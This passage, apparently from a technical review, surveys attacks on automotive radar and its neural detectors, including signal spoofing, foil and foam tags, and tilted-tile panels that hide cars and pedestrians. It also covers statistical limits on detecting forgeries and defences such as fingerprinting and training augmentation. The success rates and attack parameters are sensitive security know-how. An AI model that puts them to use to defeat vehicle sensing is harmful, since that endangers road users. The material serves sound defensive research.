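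On a spectrogram or map that scales a 60 dB range to 0–1, a false target 20 dB above the background changes its cell by 0.33, more than three times a per-cell perturbation budget of 0.10. The total change is still small, because if the false peak changes nine cells by that amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 1, compared with 22.4 for a change of 0.10 in every cell of a 224 by 224 input.

Raising the perturbation budget to 0.33 everywhere would cover the false target but would also let PGD erase or add most of the objects on the map. Limiting the number of altered cells fits spoofing better, but it does not help when a real car could produce the same peak.

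### Objects added, removed and moved by radio

The attacker in *MadRadar* listens to the victim radar for a few frames, estimates the slope, period and timing of its chirps, and then transmits matching chirps. Their delay sets the false object's distance, and an error of 20 nanoseconds moves the object by 3 metres. In simulations at 77 GHz, over 90% of 500 attack frames succeeded. With settings typical of a short-range radar, 90% of the successful attacks put the object within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of the intended values.

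To hide a real object, the attacker transmits chirps with a slightly different slope from the radar's own. Their energy spreads over the cells around the object and raises the CFAR threshold. Hiding the real object while adding a false one makes the object seem to move.

Hardware limited the physical prototype to 1.5 GHz, with range cells about 6 metres long. Its errors were larger, at most 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second in 90% of trials. It still made a car 50 metres away disappear from the victim's detections. In another test, the attacker's equipment was in the boot of a car moving away, and the victim's radar showed that car approaching.

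*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) demonstrates an attack at 77 GHz that needs no cable or synchronisation. Two automotive-grade radars faced each other 4 metres apart, one acting as the attacker. The attacker's chirps repeat slightly faster than the victim's, so some arrive while the victim is receiving, and their drifting delay looks like a moving object. With several transmitting antennas, the attacker can create false objects at different angles. Ordean and Garcia also raised the noise level until a CFAR detector that averages neighbouring cells lost every real object. A version that ranks the neighbouring cells and uses one of the higher values still detected a corner reflector, a strong test target.

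Other work makes these attacks more realistic. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a single rogue radar to forge distance and speed together, so that the false object obeyed the laws of motion. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-driving test car from the roadside and caused it to make dangerous decisions. The mmSpoof system, which uses an active reflecting array, worked against commercial automotive radars at more than 100 metres, according to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*.

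### Foam, foil and tilted tiles

An attacker can also change the echo without transmitting anything. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MetaWave*, made tags from absorbing foam, tin foil and fine copper wires. A foil tag cost about two cents, and the others cost 9 to 30 dollars. Against a 24 GHz radar with conventional signal processing, attacks on distance, angle and speed measurements succeeded in 97%, 96% and 91% of trials respectively. An attack on distance counted as a success if the radar missed the object, reported one that was not there, or was wrong by more than 0.9 metres.

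In one scenario, foil disguised as a house-rental sign stood half a metre from the kerb, and 89% of the time the radar reported the sign instead of a pedestrian in front of the car. In another, a tag hanging from a drone created a false obstacle 95% of the time. The foam is rated for 18 to 40 GHz, so its success does not carry over to 77 GHz.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, attacked a neural network directly. Their main target, RODNet, detects cars and people in maps of echo strength by distance and angle. The attack uses 3D-printed panels covered with steel-foil tiles, each 3 centimetres wide and tilted at its own angle. A tile tilted by 20 degrees, a typical value in their designs, sends its strongest reflection 40 degrees away from the radar. They chose the tilts by gradient descent on simulated echoes, which requires full knowledge of the network.

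Two panels disguised as a pizza advertisement, with a total area of 0.06 square metres, hid a car from the neural detector RODNet as the victim vehicle approached from 20 metres to 2 metres. RODNet detected the car in 95% of 2,243 frames without the panels and in 7% of 2,316 frames with them. With the panels in place, it never detected the car beyond 8 metres. Panels in a backpack reduced the detection rate for a person from 89% to 5%. In simulation, the car's panels also hid it from three other neural detectors in 50% to 72% of frames, although the attackers had designed the panels for RODNet.

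| Work | Radar | Neural network in the victim | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MadRadar* | 77 GHz simulated, 1.5 GHz physical | No | No |
| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 GHz | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 77 GHz | Yes | Not with PGD; retrained with random echo strengths |

Most of these results therefore show that an attacker can alter the radar's data, but not how a neural network would respond.

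### Identical data, identical answers

Ordean and Garcia require their false objects to be indistinguishable from real reflections. If an attacker achieves this completely, no training method or extra layers can help, because a network computes its output from its input. If a forged echo gives the network the same data as a real car, it must accept both or reject both.

The argument extends to forgeries that are only nearly perfect. Suppose a network accepts a share a of real cars and a share b of forgeries. Then

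a − b ≤ D

where D, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of data differ statistically. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With D = 0.1, a network that accepts 99% of real cars must also accept at least 89% of the forgeries.

Processing can reduce D but never increase it. A trace of the forgery in the raw samples may disappear when the radar discards phase or reduces the map to a few points, so a forgery detector should work as early in the processing chain as possible.

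The limit applies only to the data the network receives. Earlier frames, a camera or a change in the radar's own waveform can add information. Sun and colleagues propose changing the waveform at random and checking whether the returning signal changes to match. *MadRadar* reports that no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported such changes at the time, and it tested a simple version. The victim radar shifted the start of each frame by up to about 3 microseconds, which corresponds to 450 metres of range. The attacker could then no longer place false objects accurately, but it detected the defence and switched to a signal that hid the real car.

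Zhu and colleagues simulated an injected false object beside a real car to test whether it would hide the car from RODNet, a neural detector. RODNet still detected the car in 85% of frames. They explain that the network recognises the pattern of reflections from the car, which the injected signal does not change. The test did not measure how often RODNet reported the false object as a car, so it is only partial evidence that neural detectors resist spoofing.

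### Traces of a forgery

Real forgeries are imperfect, and a network might learn their flaws from recorded attacks. Several flaws are plausible:

- **Shape.** A car reflects from several places, while a simple attack produces one point. UC San Diego's *Team Develops New Attacker Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*, an article about mmSpoof, suggests using a high-resolution radar to pick out the true reflection.
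- **Timing.** The 1.09-metre error in the *MadRadar* simulations spans more than 20 range cells of that radar. If the error varies between frames, the object's position will jump in a way that does not match its measured speed.
- **Strength.** When the distance halves, a real car's echo grows by 12 dB, but the signal from a transmitter at constant power grows by only 6 dB.
- **Electronics.** Each transmitter distorts its signal slightly. Sun and colleagues use such differences, called a radio fingerprint, to separate forged signals from genuine ones.

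An attacker can remove some of these traces by sending several delayed copies of the signal to imitate an extended object and adjusting the power as the false object approaches. A network that has learned one device's flaws may therefore fail against a better device.

Chen and colleagues provide the closest evidence on an unfamiliar device. They applied Sun and colleagues' fingerprinting approach to their tags, using statistics of the signal's magnitude and phase. The detector did little better than guessing because a passive tag reflects the radar's own signal, so there is no second transmitter to identify. This shows that a detector designed for one type of attack can fail on another, but it does not show how well a network would recognise a new transmitter of a familiar type.

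To find that out, a tester could record attacks from several transmitters, train the network on all but one and test it on the one left out, then repeat this for each transmitter. The training data should include the same scenes with each transmitter switched on but not producing a false object. Otherwise the network might learn to recognise the test site or the attacker's parked car. No such test of a radar network appears to have been published.

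The share of forgeries in the training data also affects how probable the network considers a forgery. Suppose one in 100,000 car-like echoes on the road is forged, and a certain trace is 1,000 times as common in forgeries as in real echoes. An echo with the trace is still about 100 times as likely to be real as forged. A network trained on equal numbers of real and forged echoes would instead give it a 99.9% probability of being forged, and the car might not brake. The designer has to correct the network's probabilities for the rate of forgery expected on the road, and the car should check a suspicious echo against other sensors before ignoring it.

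### A weakened echo and a lost one

Training can help with a hidden object only if some of its echo remains. A foam that absorbs 20 dB leaves a hundredth of the reflected power. A car whose echo was 45 dB above the noise would still be 25 dB above it, and a network could learn to detect it. A pedestrian whose echo was 15 dB above the noise would end up 5 dB below it. If the data then look the same as those from an empty road, the limit on forgeries applies here too, and a network that reports the pedestrian must also report one on the empty road.

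When *MadRadar* removes an object by raising the CFAR threshold, the object disappears from the point cloud, but its echo may remain in the range-Doppler map. A network that takes the map as input might therefore detect a car that a point-cloud network cannot. In the simulations, detection fell steeply at about 25 metres, where the attack signal and the echo arrived with equal power. At 50 metres the echo would be 12 dB weaker than the attack signal. Whether it would still be visible in the map depends on how widely the processing spreads the attack signal.

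TileMask's panels cover only a small part of the car, so the rest still reflects. Zhu and colleagues based a defence on this. They found the 30% of the car's surface that most influenced the network and randomly varied the strength of the echoes from that part during training. They also added a penalty to the loss for relying more on that part than on the rest. In simulation, the attack's success rate against RODNet fell from 92% to 34%. For three other detectors, the rate after retraining was 30%, 35% and 46%.

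This is the most relevant training result for concealment, and it came from augmentation based on the physics of the attack. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a car that disappears in a third of frames is still dangerous. They do not state whether they redesigned the tiles for each retrained network. If they did not, an attacker who redesigned them could probably hide the car more often. They also do not report how retraining affected detection without an attack.

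### A comparison from cameras

*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related attack on camera-based detectors, so it is not evidence about radar. The attack optimises the shape and surface of a 3D object and renders it beside vehicles in driving scenes, which makes the detector miss or misplace the vehicles even though they are unchanged. The object stays in the same place in the scene across cameras and frames, and nearer objects cover it correctly.

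They also tested the object on a detector fine-tuned on PGD examples. PGD limits how far each pixel may change, while the rendered object replaces every pixel it covers, so training within the PGD budget gives no guarantee against the object, although it might still help. Adversarial training and spoofing differ in the same way for radar.

The same experiment could be done on radar with Zhu and colleagues' panels. A tester could train one copy of RODNet on PGD examples and another with random echo strengths, design new panels for each, and drive towards the same car. Foil beside the car, like Chen and colleagues' rental sign, would be a closer equivalent of the object in *SABER* than the panels.
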